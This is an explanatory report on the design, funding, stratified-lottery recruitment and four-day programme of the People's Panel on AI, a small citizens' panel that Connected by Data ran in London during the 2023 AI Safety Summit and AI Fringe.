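# The People's Panel on AI, 2023: how it was designed, recruited and run

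## Setting up the panel: purpose, partners and money

The People's Panel on AI was a group of twelve members of the public, eleven by the end, who met in London from 31 October to 3 November 2023. They listened to experts talk about artificial intelligence and then gave a public verdict on what they had heard. The panel ran alongside a UK government summit on AI and a larger programme of talks in London. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the panel. It is a different project from the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI, which Manchester Metropolitan University set up to involve marginalised residents.

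The government's event, the AI Safety Summit, was held at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers were to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development". "Frontier AI" was the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Attendance was by invitation only. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Summit, expected about 100 people, split roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Civil society here meant organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how data and AI affect society. The institute is on the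 UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The programme in London was the AI Fringe, five days of events from 30 October to 3 November, with the main talks at the British Library. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran it with partners that included Google DeepMind, Accenture, the British Academy, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It was independent of the Summit, as AIhub noted in *AI Fringe* (2023), and its organisers wanted a platform for all communities, including those that such debates usually leave out. The AI Fringe's own report on the week describes the discussion as "deliberately open to the public", but Open Future wrote in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that the Fringe ended up inviting mostly businesses and nonprofits. Open Future is a European think tank that later invited the panel's organiser to give a talk.

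Connected by Data responded by recruiting members of the public to form what political scientists call a mini-public. John Gastil of Penn State University, interviewed for newDemocracy's *Episode 3* (2020), defines a mini-public as a randomly selected group with a specific task. The group deliberates, which for Gastil essentially means weighing evidence, concerns and perspectives before deciding or recommending anything. Random selection matters because an open invitation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. In *Involving the public in AI policymaking*, Connected by Data calls its version a "deliberative review", in which the mini-public observes and questions a debate between other people, then assesses it in public.

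### A podcast and a concept note

The idea came from a podcast episode about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. After listening to it, Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, sent round what he called "a rough concept note" for a citizens' review of the coming Summit and Fringe. His argument, on Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* page, was that if everyone is going to feel the effects of AI, industry, government and elite institutions should not be the only ones shaping the debate.

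Davies did not name the episode. It was probably newDemocracy's *Episode 1* (2020), an interview with Ned Crosby and Pat Benn, who worked on both things he mentions. Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971, while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. In a citizens' jury, randomly selected citizens hear witnesses and reason their way to a shared view. Some later juries judged other people's positions, which is close to what Davies had in mind. One assessed where the candidates for governor of Minnesota stood on the issues in 1990, and another did the same for US Senate candidates in Pennsylvania. Crosby and Benn then spent more than a decade getting a form of the jury into Oregon's election system.

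Oregon's citizens can put proposed laws on the ballot, and voters often face measures they know little about. A state commission picks one or more of these measures for review and assembles a panel of 18 to 24 voters for each. The commission has to balance each panel by place of residence, party, voting history and age, in that order of priority, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*. The panel normally sits for four days. Advocates for and against the measure get equal time, and the panellists question them and independent experts. The panellists then write a one-page Citizens' Statement of the information they found strongest and most reliable, which the state prints in the pamphlet that goes to every registered voter. Panellists receive travel costs and roughly the state's average daily wage.

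There is some evidence that this works. Researchers found that voters who had read a Citizens' Statement knew more about the measure, and were more confident in what they knew, than a control group who had not read one. That finding comes from a briefing on the Oregon Legislature's website. A student fellow attached to Healthy Democracy, the nonprofit that designed the review, compiled the briefing, so it is not an independent account.

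Like the Oregon panels, the London panel used a lottery with demographic targets, ran for four days, heard expert witnesses and ended with a public statement. But an Oregon panel reviews a fixed text with one side for it and one against, so the moderators can give each side equal time and an outsider can check that they did. The Summit and the Fringe offered many speakers on many topics and no single proposal to accept or reject, which made balance much harder to define, let alone verify. The London panel also had no equivalent of the voters' pamphlet, which carries the Oregon panel's statement to people shortly before they vote on the text it discusses, so Connected by Data had to find its own audience.

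### Six weeks from design to delivery

The project took six weeks, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), so it started around 22 September, counting back from the panel's last day. By 11 October the facilitators could announce the panel's size, recruiter, supporters and planned public report in Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all*. The partnership therefore came together in about three weeks. The twelve members first met on 25 October, in a two-hour Zoom session described by Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023). They began work in London six days later and presented their recommendations on Friday 3 November.

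Henrietta Hopkins, a director of Hopkins Van Mil, which facilitated the panel, said afterwards that its speed set it apart from other projects her firm had run. She had worried that working so fast would not do deliberation justice, but was persuaded that the panel had done so, and began trying to use what she called "lightning deliberation" in other projects.

Connected by Data took six weeks to add the panel to an event that others were already staging. It did not have to build a recruitment system or put on a week of expert talks, so organisers without that support may need longer. Open Future, reporting on Davies's talk, attributed the model's success partly to the Sortition Foundation's methods and tools and, "very importantly", to the Fringe's budget and set-up.

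### Who did what, and who paid

The work divided among eight organisations.

| Organisation | Main task | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Connected by Data | Organised the project | Wrote the concept note, daily bulletins and final write-up |
| Sortition Foundation | Recruited the members by lottery | None known |
| Hopkins Van Mil | Facilitated the deliberation | Wrote the summary of findings |
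| Milltown Partners | Ran the AI Fringe | Sat on the advisory group |
| Mozilla Foundation | Anchor funder | Supplied a speaker on the first day |
| Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery | Funder | Helped provide a session with scientists |
| Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public | Funder | Ran the session with scientists; sat on the advisory group |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Paid for the independent evaluation | Sat on the advisory group |

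The reporting was in three parts. Hopkins Van Mil typed up flip-charts and transcribed sessions to produce its summary findings. The independent evaluator reported separately, and Connected by Data drew on both for its final write-up. Davies set out this sequence in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023). The bulletins quote the evaluator without naming them.

The early announcements list Mozilla, the Accelerate Programme, the Kavli Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute together as supporters. In a later account, Connected by Data says the first three funded the project and the Ada Lovelace Institute funded the evaluation. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, was the "anchor funder", the main backer that other funders join. It said it supported the panel because the public should influence the direction of AI and civil society should be included in discussions about it.

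The two Cambridge bodies gave help in kind as well as money. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public says Connected by Data and Hopkins Van Mil approached its team, which was working with the Accelerate Programme and ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative. For the Fringe, the three were already preparing a Hopes and Fears Lab, a pop-up space where members of the public talk with researchers. ai@cam announced beforehand that the panel would visit the lab on 1 November.

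The partners' public web pages don't give a total cost or say how much each funder contributed. Connected by Data says only that a deliberative review "isn't free" but makes up a small share of an event's total cost, and it urges hosts to budget for one. Without figures for either the panel or the Fringe, outsiders can't check that. It is also unclear whether the Fringe contributed cash, or rooms and access that would otherwise have cost money. The Oregon commission's list of expenses is a better budgeting guide for organisers. It includes travel, hotels, meals, care for children or elderly relatives, and payment for each panellist's time. Facilitation, recruitment and evaluation are additional expenses.

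The table also shows some overlapping interests. Milltown Partners ran one of the events under review and helped to advise the reviewers. The Ada Lovelace Institute advised the project, paid for its evaluation and had its own place at the Summit. Mozilla was a partner of the Fringe, paid for much of the panel and supplied one of its early speakers, Abeba Birhane. These overlaps are not surprising in a small field with only six weeks available, and they are not evidence that anyone steered the members. But the evaluation was "independent" only in the sense that it was independent of Connected by Data and Hopkins Van Mil, since its funder was also involved in the project.

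### The organisers' reasons

Connected by Data's most specific complaint was that the government's engagement before the Summit had involved "few (if any) direct discussions with members of the public". Davies made it in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023), written on the panel's first day. He added that the government seemed to see communication campaigns as the cure for public mistrust, whereas he wanted open conversation.

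The first part of this is consistent with the UK government's summary of its pre-Summit engagement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Officials describe 24 events and "an ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". The partners for that dialogue were the British Academy, the Royal Society, the technology trade body techUK, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum and the Alan Turing Institute. Officials also list round tables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks, and ministers' meetings with representatives of the media, business, charities and research. Ordinary citizens come closest to appearing in the mentions of meetings with "community groups" and of online question-and-answer sessions, held by the technology secretary Michelle Donelan on LinkedIn and by Clifford on Twitter. In British policy work, a "public dialogue" usually means a facilitated discussion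 among recruited members of the public, and officials list no event of that kind.

Ministers did have some information about public opinion. By late October the government had published an international survey of attitudes to AI safety, and one of its units had published research on how the public saw the use of large AI models in public services. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* reported both at the time. Davies's claim was only about direct discussion, and the government's account does little to contradict it.

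His remark about communication campaigns is less fair. The UK government summary includes the view that more communication about AI's benefits would help with "public scepticism and fears, which are hindering its adoption", but officials were recording what people had said at the events and stated that the views were not government policy. Participants also stressed the importance of hearing public views and suggested that citizen engagement is central to understanding how AI and society interact.

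Although surveys already existed, Davies argued on the *People's Panel on AI* verdict page that deliberation can "dig deeper than polling or public attitude surveys" and bring out people's considered opinions. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a more careful case at an event that Connected by Data held after the panel. Reeve said that large surveys are useful for capturing the attitudes of many people, while deliberation is more useful where a policy involves trade-offs that people need time to work through. Reeve also cited the institute's own research, in which attitudes to AI changed with the particular use or technology. That is a good reason to doubt answers to a general question about "AI". Twelve people still cannot measure national opinion, and the organisers accepted this limit. The panel's section of the AI Fringe report says that "no one group can speak for the entire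 public".

A common objection to public participation in technology policy is that it is too slow, so the technology has moved on before the citizens report. Connected by Data also hoped the six-week project would show "no necessary mismatch" between the pace of public engagement and that of technical development. The project could show this only for one panel reviewing one week of events. It was not designed to test whether a slower, larger assembly could keep up with AI.

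These practical points rested on a view about who has the right to decide. In *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay published after the panel, Connected by Data founder Jeni Tennison and Davies argue that the people affected by a technology, rather than its sellers, should have the moral authority to make ethical decisions about its use. On this view, members of the public need no technical training to contribute, because the relevant knowledge is of their own jobs, schools and neighbourhoods.

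### A campaigner's project without a commission

Connected by Data was therefore not a neutral host. On 30 October, the day before the panel gathered in London, it released an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-ordinated with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign. Cantwell-Corn reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) that the letter had more than 100 signatories, including Mozilla. They called the Summit a "closed door event" and said that it was too concerned with speculation about distant existential risks and had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. A November issue of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* describes the letter and the panel as the organisation's two big initiatives around the Summit.

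A sceptic could fairly ask whether such an organiser would have welcomed a finding that public participation was a waste of time. Crosby's Jefferson Center, which ran many of the American citizens' juries, avoids taking positions on policy largely for this reason. Connected by Data took positions freely, and protected the panel by having other organisations run the lottery, the facilitation and the evaluation. This was a real safeguard against a hand-picked group or a scripted discussion, but a weaker one against a shared outlook, since the main funder had signed the same letter.

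No public authority had asked for the panel either, so the organisers could choose their own subject, criticise the government and start within weeks, without a department having to approve the plan. But no minister had promised to read the recommendations or reply to them, and the members had no seat at Bletchley Park and could follow proceedings only by livestream. Oregon's review also depends on private donations, but its commission works under a statute that bars gifts from companies, unions and political action committees, and guarantees its panel's words a place in the voters' pamphlet. The London panel had neither rule. Connected by Data wrote that such a review may not make the public decision-makers but can give them a voice that influences the people who are.

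## Recruiting twelve people by stratified lottery

Connected by Data had the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies and similar panels, select the panel's members. As a group that campaigns on AI, Connected by Data had good reason not to pick them itself. Between 2017 and 2018, a rogue employee filled seven places on the Irish Citizens' Assembly with his personal connections, and activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations used this to question whether it was biased. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) cites the case to explain why organisers choose members by lottery.

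### From an opt-in list to a panel

The Foundation began with a list of people who had opted in to hear about exercises of this kind. It sent them information about the panel, and more than 490 expressed an interest. It then drew twelve of these volunteers by stratified lottery, a random draw constrained so that the group meets set targets for traits such as age and gender. Davies gave these figures in the first bulletin. According to Open Future, the organisers then contacted the twelve by phone or email, depending on their digital literacy, and introduced them to the project in an online session.

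Tennison and Davies list seven criteria for the draw. Davies's bulletin gives results for six of them.

| Criterion | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Age | 22 to 70 |
| Gender | Even split |
| Ethnicity | "Broadly matching" the UK population |
| Familiarity with AI | From confident explainers to complete newcomers |
| Region | Members from across England |
| Rural or urban home | Both |
| Deprivation of the local area | Not given |

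Education is missing from the list. *Sortition Services* (2025), the Sortition Foundation's brochure for clients, includes education "or another measure of socio-economic status" among the typical targets. Local deprivation presumably filled that role here. It is a rough substitute, because a graduate renting in a poor neighbourhood counts towards the target for deprived areas.

The brochure also promises clients a breakdown comparing the population, the volunteers and the people selected. Davies described only the people selected, so readers of the bulletins can't tell how unrepresentative the 490 volunteers were or how much the lottery had to correct for that.

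### Why familiarity with AI was a criterion

Organisers often add a trait related to the topic to the usual demographic ones. Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, had a target for people's views on climate change. The organisers of the People's Panel did not explain why they asked about AI, but it was probably because people who already use and follow AI are more likely to volunteer for four days of talks about it. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia warn of a similar case, in which choosing a panel on AI regulation by asking for technical knowledge might skew it towards young, educated and tech-savvy people and leave out others with just as much at stake.

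Balancing the panel on familiarity with AI did not ensure a balance of attitudes towards it. A newcomer who fears AI and a newcomer who can't wait to try it fill the same target, so the panel could still have leaned one way on whether AI is a good thing. The organisers also had no census figure to aim at, since the census doesn't ask about AI. They must have relied on a survey or their own judgement, but Davies does not say which.

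Under this criterion, the lottery deliberately included people who felt able to explain what AI is and how it works. In the panel's section of the AI Fringe report, the organisers later described members who had "little knowledge about AI" at the start of the week and were contributing recommendations by the end. That description was presumably true of only some members.

### How a stratified lottery works

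A plain random draw from the volunteers would have been simpler, but it would have reproduced any skew among them, which can be large. In Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia writes that 63% of the 1,727 volunteers for Climate Assembly UK had the highest level of education in the British system, compared with 27% of the public.

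Organisers therefore set a separate target for each trait. The Sortition Foundation's *Why Sortition Algorithms?*, an online explainer, uses the example of choosing eight people from sixteen. The targets are exactly four men and four women, and between three and five northerners. Many groups of eight meet all the targets, and the lottery has to pick one of them.

The most intuitive way to run a stratified lottery is to draw twelve names at random, check them against the targets, and redraw all twelve until a group meets every target. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes this method as easy to explain to practitioners and politicians but "hopelessly slow" for real assemblies. There are about 3.5 × 10²³ ways to choose twelve people from 490, and with seven sets of targets the great majority would probably fail.

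Selection software takes shortcuts that can be unfair to individual volunteers. The Sortition Foundation's older program, which researchers call LEGACY, filled a panel one person at a time. If the panel was short of people aged 30 to 44, it might pick one at random, then pick a Londoner if the panel was short of those. If it could not complete the panel, it started again. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) compared LEGACY with a replacement called LEXIMIN on data from ten real panels. (Brett Hennig, a co-author, is from the Foundation.) In the largest case, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. LEGACY gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less, which in practice shut them out.

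LEXIMIN instead builds up a collection of complete panels that meet every target and gives each panel a probability. It adjusts these probabilities until the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as the targets permit, then draws a panel. On the same data, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. The Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021, so it probably used that program or a close variant for the People's Panel, although the bulletins don't name one.

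Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, call it mathematically impossible for a selection program to give every volunteer an equal chance while correcting a skewed pool. With twelve places for 490 volunteers, the average chance was about 2.4%. Suppose that 350 of the volunteers were confident about AI and 140 were new to it (these two numbers are invented), and that the target was six seats for each group. The average would still be 2.4%, but a confident volunteer would have had 6 chances in 350, or 1.7%, and a newcomer 6 in 140, or 4.3%.

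Unequal chances also give people a reason to lie. Volunteers usually describe themselves on a form, and Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia warn that someone with a low chance may be tempted to misreport a trait that organisers can't check. Familiarity with AI is hard to check, so an enthusiast who guessed that few newcomers had volunteered could have posed as one. Nothing suggests that anyone did, and volunteers would have had to guess who else was in the pool.

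### What twelve seats can hold

Each seat on a panel of twelve is 8.3% of the total, so the panel can match the proportions of the population only roughly. About 80% of people in the UK live in urban areas. Climate Assembly UK could match that exactly, with 88 urban seats and 22 rural ones. With twelve seats, the same split would be 9.6 urban and 2.4 rural, so the organisers would have had to choose between two rural members (17%) and three (25%).

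A bigger problem is that twelve people cannot cover every combination of traits. Even if each of the seven criteria had only two levels, such as rural and urban or older and younger, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and at least 116 would have no panel member. Region and age have more than two levels, so the actual number of combinations is higher.

Targets set for one trait at a time don't address this. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel with the right share of women and the right share of young people but too few young women. A panel of twelve could meet the gender target with six women and six men, and the age target with six people under 45 and six over 45, even if all the women were over 45. Organisers can also set targets for combinations of traits, but the Foundation says in its explainer that they generally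 don't because "the maths gets complicated fast". With a panel of twelve, they would run out of seats before the maths became a problem.

A lottery can also represent traits that nobody measured, but it does so less reliably when the group is small. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia point out that if 17% of a population had been victims of identity theft, a simple lottery of 100 people drawn from that whole population would include about 17 of them without anyone setting a target. Twelve people drawn in the same way would include about two on average, and about one panel in nine would have none. Even a perfect lottery therefore can't guarantee that a twelve-person panel on AI will include someone with an experience that could shape the discussion a good deal, such as having an algorithm reject their job application.

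### An opt-in list or a letter through the door

The Foundation's standard service recruits from a database of addresses, such as the Royal Mail's, rather than from a list of willing people. For an assembly of 50, it picks 15,000 households at random and posts each an invitation. People who respond give their details, and a second lottery chooses among them. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, puts the number of letters for UK processes at 5,000 to 10,000 and says there are other ways to recruit.

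People still select themselves when they are invited by letter. Climate Assembly UK's organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got roughly one volunteer for every 17 letters, which is why so many of the volunteers were highly educated. People who never open their post are also missing. But everyone at a listed address in the area has some chance of hearing about the assembly, and people select themselves only once, when they decide whether to answer.

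The 490 volunteers for the People's Panel had selected themselves twice, by joining the list and then by responding. Anyone who wasn't on the list had no chance of being chosen, however well they fitted the targets. The targets could correct the balance of ages or regions among the volunteers, but not any other differences between people who sign up to such a list and people who don't. Those who sign up may be more confident in meetings, or more convinced that public participation is worthwhile. The second possibility is especially awkward for this panel, because its organisers wanted to show the value of public participation and its recommendations asked for more of it.

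The list was probably used to save time, although Davies does not say so. At the Foundation's usual rate of 300 letters per seat, filling twelve places would have needed only about 3,600 letters. But designing, printing and posting them and then waiting for replies takes time, and the whole project had six weeks. An organiser with a few more weeks could remove the first round of self-selection by sending what looks like a modest number of letters.

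### Who could spare four weekdays

The organisers raised two of the targets, according to Open Future's account of Davies's talk, one of them to include more members from ethnic minorities than a proportional share. The account gives no reason, but a proportional target for a group of twelve can leave someone as the only member of a minority in the room. The higher target is reasonably consistent with Davies's statement that the panel's ethnic diversity broadly matched the UK's, because each member made up 8.3% of the panel and one extra member could make both descriptions true.

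The higher target for retired people had a more practical reason, which was that they could come to London at short notice. Targets normally counteract the skew among volunteers, but this one followed it. Retirement isn't among the seven criteria that Tennison and Davies list, so it is unclear whether the Foundation treated it as a separate target or allowed for it through age.

The panel met from Tuesday to Friday, and Davies noted that members travelled in from across England on the first morning. That timetable is hard on people who can't get four days off work at a few weeks' notice, parents and carers who have no one to take over, and people whose health makes travel difficult. Some of them still took part. Tennison and Davies mention carers, civil servants and tearoom owners among the members, alongside retired engineers. But the panel's subjects included the effect of AI on jobs, and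 the people with most to lose from it were among those least able to attend.

Offering money can widen the pool of volunteers. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisers of citizens' assemblies usually pay participants and cover their travel. The bulletins contain no information about what the People's Panel offered its members.

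### Eleven members and the word "representative"

Twelve people joined the introductory call, but the AI Fringe report names eleven members, and Connected by Data (2024) also describes a group of eleven. The public accounts don't explain who left, when or why. With eleven members, the panel could no longer have the equal numbers of men and women that Davies had reported, and each member made up 9.1% of it.

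Losing one person is common. The Foundation's standard service includes phoning the people it has selected and replacing any who can no longer come, and many organisers keep alternates on standby for later dropouts. But dropouts are not random. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. A large assembly can absorb a few such losses, but on a panel of twelve, the person who leaves may have been the only member from their demographic group.

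Both the organisers and the facilitators called the members "representative". Hopkins Van Mil promised "12 representative members of the public" on 11 October, two weeks before the members first met, so the word then described an intention. On the verdict page, Davies calls the members "diverse" in one paragraph and "representative" in another. "Diverse" is the better word because, although the lottery produced a wide spread of ages, places and experience of AI, the members came from a list of willing participants, and the organisers adjusted one target to fit who was available.

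The bulletins consistently describe the members as coming from England, and Davies's second bulletin included a map of where they had come from. On that evidence, the panel had nobody from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, although it was responding to a UK government summit and made recommendations for the whole UK. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, however, wrote that the Foundation had selected the members "from across the UK".

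The organisers replied that no one group can speak for the whole public and that the members did not agree on everything anyway. This is a reasonable defence of running a small panel, but it does little to justify calling the eleven members "representative", as the AI Fringe report does one paragraph before making that point.

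## Running the week: learning and deliberation in London

Davies reported that on the two-hour Zoom call on 25 October, some members described using AI at work or planning holidays with ChatGPT, while others had never used an AI tool. Many of their positive examples came from healthcare. They worried about social media algorithms, manipulated information, jobs, over-reliance on AI and AI getting into the wrong hands. The organisers explained the next steps so that members would arrive with what Open Future calls a "shared understanding".

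The organisers asked each member for one word to sum up how they felt about AI. The answers included "frightened", "trepidation" and "nervous", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Tennison and Davies later wrote that fear was the predominant emotion at the start, but the answers look more mixed. Only three of the ten different words plainly express fear. If all twelve members gave one word each, at most five chose one of those three.

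Tennison and Davies list four tasks for the week in London. The members were to summarise what they learned, assess it against their hopes and expectations, envision how people might be involved in future decisions about AI, and make recommendations. The third task was less neutral than the first two, because it presupposed that the public should be involved and left open only how. Members could have answered "hardly at all", but a question about how to involve people invites proposals for more participation, which Connected by Data campaigns for.

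### Tuesday: everyday AI, then the experts

The members travelled in on Tuesday morning. In *Speech at AI UK Conference by member of People's Panel on AI*, Margaret (2024) describes setting off to meet "ten strangers", so the twelfth member had probably dropped out by then. Margaret worked in a busy tearoom and doubted she could absorb new information after years without that sort of challenge.

After introductions, the group talked about AI already part of their lives, such as social media feeds, smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery. People can say what they like and dislike about a smart speaker without knowing how it works, and their answers can guide rules for newer technology. Members asked, for instance, whether the default settings for who controls a speaker's recordings should change. Davies inferred from this discussion that learning more about particular technologies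 might lead people to trust some more and others less.

In the afternoon the members went to the British Library for their first Fringe sessions. They heard Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister, and Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times. A panel that included the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the Conservative MP Chloe Smith then discussed why a conversation about AI safety was needed.

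The day ended with an hour of reflection. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, a cognitive scientist known for auditing the datasets behind AI models, helped with this session. The concerns Davies noted that day included data that perpetuates inequality and too little effort to make datasets fair. These are close to Birhane's own research interests, and she spoke last, so she may have influenced them considerably. Members also learned about "model collapse", the way models can deteriorate when developers train them on other models' output.

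### Wednesday: conversations with scientists and a question from the floor

Wednesday had the most small-group work. In the morning, the members used generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request. They also had their own session at the Hopes and Fears Lab, where they sat at cardboard tables and talked one to one with scientists about AI and health, work, creativity or truth. Each table had a 15-minute timer, which people could turn over to keep talking. One visitor, who had been sceptical about discussing AI and truth, said the timer ran out twice.

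This format suits questions that people might not want to ask in front of a conference audience. It can also help the scientists. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said explaining his work in plain terms sometimes changes how he thinks about his scientific questions. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, which ran the lab, reported that several people called these conversations a highlight of their week.

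At the British Library, the members attended a Fringe session on public voice and AI, where speakers argued for lasting ways to involve the public. During questions, the members asked whether the whole debate was the wrong way round and should "start from talking about what is good for society" rather than from technology. Break-out groups worked on the same idea that evening. According to Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, they considered starting points such as "How do we want to work?", "How do we want to travel?" and "Do we need school and education?"

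Helena Hollis, a social researcher at Connected by Data, later explained this approach in the Computer Weekly article *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. She said that asking what AI can do limits the discussion to certain people, but anyone "who lives a life" can say what sort of life they want. Members took this approach when discussing the creative industries, asking whether faster scriptwriting was worth having if people lost jobs or there was less room for creativity.

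Starting from social goals works less well for dangers that few people have any experience of. People can draw on daily life to discuss job applications and hospital appointments, but it gives them very little basis for judging whether a future model could help someone build a weapon, the sort of risk the Summit had been called to discuss.

At the end of the day, members went back over their hopes and fears to see what had changed. Their interest in medicine had become more specific, and they had new concerns about education, climate change and who owns AI. One member was "still on the fence" but had "different hopes and concerns".

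### What the members learned from ChatGPT

In one of Wednesday morning's sessions, someone asked ChatGPT who the UK's prime minister was. It named Boris Johnson, as of its last update in January 2022. Johnson had left office in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak, the second prime minister since then, was hosting the Summit that opened that day.

The mistake was a useful introduction to how language models work. A model learns from a fixed collection of text that ends at a date called the training cut-off. It learns nothing later until its developers train it again, which is expensive. ChatGPT's answer was therefore correct for January 2022 but nearly two years out of date. For many members this was one of the day's big surprises, and one said, "ChatGPT can't tell us anything after 2022."

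It also raised the question of who chooses the data, which linked the exercise to Tuesday's discussion of datasets. After talking to the scientists at the lab, members reasoned about medicine in a similar way. One said that AI learns from existing data, and "if there isn't data, it can't be better than an existing doctor". Another comment was that AI mainly seemed to save time. A facilitator summed up, "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." Tennison and Davies attribute this to members having come to see AI as less magical and more like a tool they could use.

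That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin: the impressions of the people running the panel and a few anonymous quotations, with no count of how many members changed their minds. One member quoted in the AI Fringe report became more hopeful, but said this was because "a lot of the stuff I was going to say is already there". Another stopped hoping that AI would go away and decided to learn about it, which is at least partly resignation. The facilitator quoted in the same report says that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears, and credits the range of perspectives and the conversations with experts as well as the hands-on sessions.

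Chatbots have since largely overcome the limitation that surprised the members. OpenAI was already offering web browsing to paying ChatGPT users in autumn 2023, and it extended web search to free users over the following year or so. The leading chatbots now routinely look up current events, so they can name the prime minister or give today's weather. The underlying models still have training cut-offs and can give outdated answers when search is turned off. To repeat the exercise, a facilitator would have to turn search off first or have members check a chatbot's answer against the sources it cites.

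The change also weakens the argument that AI's limits are a reason for hope. Members who felt better about AI because it couldn't keep up with the news might have reason to change their minds today, while those who felt better because they had learned that developers choose its data would not.

### Thursday: work, the Summit and who should govern AI

On Thursday the facilitators moved the members from exploring AI to considering what industry, academia, government and civil society should do about it. The day began at the British Library with a Fringe session on the future of work, a subject members had raised on the Zoom call. The speakers listed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) included people from Lloyds Banking Group, the AI company Faculty, the human resources body CIPD, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Institute for the Future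 of Work, but nobody from a trade union.

The members then went to the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre, for a deliberation session. There they watched recordings of working groups reporting their conclusions at the Summit's closing plenary in Bletchley Park the day before, which gave them something to respond to.

Back at the library, they had a session of their own with four experts on the roles that different organisations should play in governing AI:

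- Katie Arthur, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology
- Martin Tisné, from Luminate Strategic Initiatives, a philanthropic body
- Jack Stilgoe, from the research programme Responsible AI UK
- Abigail Gilbert, from the Institute for the Future of Work

The Fringe programme could not have provided this, because a conference audience gets only a few questions at the end. Nobody on this panel came from an AI company, although industry was one of the four sectors under discussion. Gilbert was also listed as a speaker for that morning's session, and Stilgoe had praised the People's Panel from the Fringe stage the day before.

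The last Fringe session was about protecting democratic institutions. The speakers included Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, Andy Parsons of the software company Adobe, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. At the Summit on Wednesday, Schaake had highlighted calls to give randomly selected citizens a place in AI advisory bodies, Connected by Data reported.

The members ended the day by writing a "postcard from the future", describing the world in 2028 if AI was going well. They imagined individual tuition, a more efficient health service, higher crop yields and better use of land for housing. They also wanted support for people who had lost their jobs, and less time on screens. The exercise was meant to bring out values and priorities before the members drafted their recommendations. Its wording left no room for things going badly, but the panel partly balanced this by discussing "red lines"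 that AI should not cross, such as replacing human contact where that is the better option.

### Friday morning, and the record of the discussions

The members had Friday morning to review the Fringe and the Summit and agree on recommendations, before presenting them at 13:30 at Friends House, a Quaker conference centre near Euston station. They had already gathered much of the material because each day's timetable, which Margaret called "carefully constructed", alternated between new information and facilitated discussion. This meant that members didn't have to remember four days of talks until Friday, and the facilitators could see what had confused or interested them before the next round.

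The two facilitators, Jamie and Henrietta, also worked to build members' confidence, which Hopkins Van Mil had announced as an aim beforehand. Margaret recalls that they persuaded the group that no comment would seem silly, and that members were soon talking so heatedly that the pair could hardly write fast enough. The facilitators kept detailed notes and recordings of the sessions for their later report.

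Connected by Data's staff observed the panel and published daily bulletins within hours, with what Davies called "a few selected insights and observations". Davies gives the recommendations in full in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, but does not say how the members, who disagreed on some points, settled on the wording, whether they voted, or which proposals they dropped. Anyone repeating the exercise will have to find their own way to turn a morning's discussion into a list that the whole group can present.

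### A programme the organisers did not write

The organisers of a citizens' jury normally choose the witnesses, but the People's Panel spent much of its time listening to speakers whom the Fringe had chosen for a different audience. The Panel's organisers could decide which sessions to attend, add experts of their own and leave time for discussion.

The panel members' assessment of the Fringe is based on only part of it. They started on Tuesday and so missed all of Monday, when, according to Connected by Data, the Fringe held discussions on AI hype, inclusivity and how to stop AI from widening gaps in society. AIhub gives that day's theme as "AI for everyone". It was probably the day closest to the members' own concerns.

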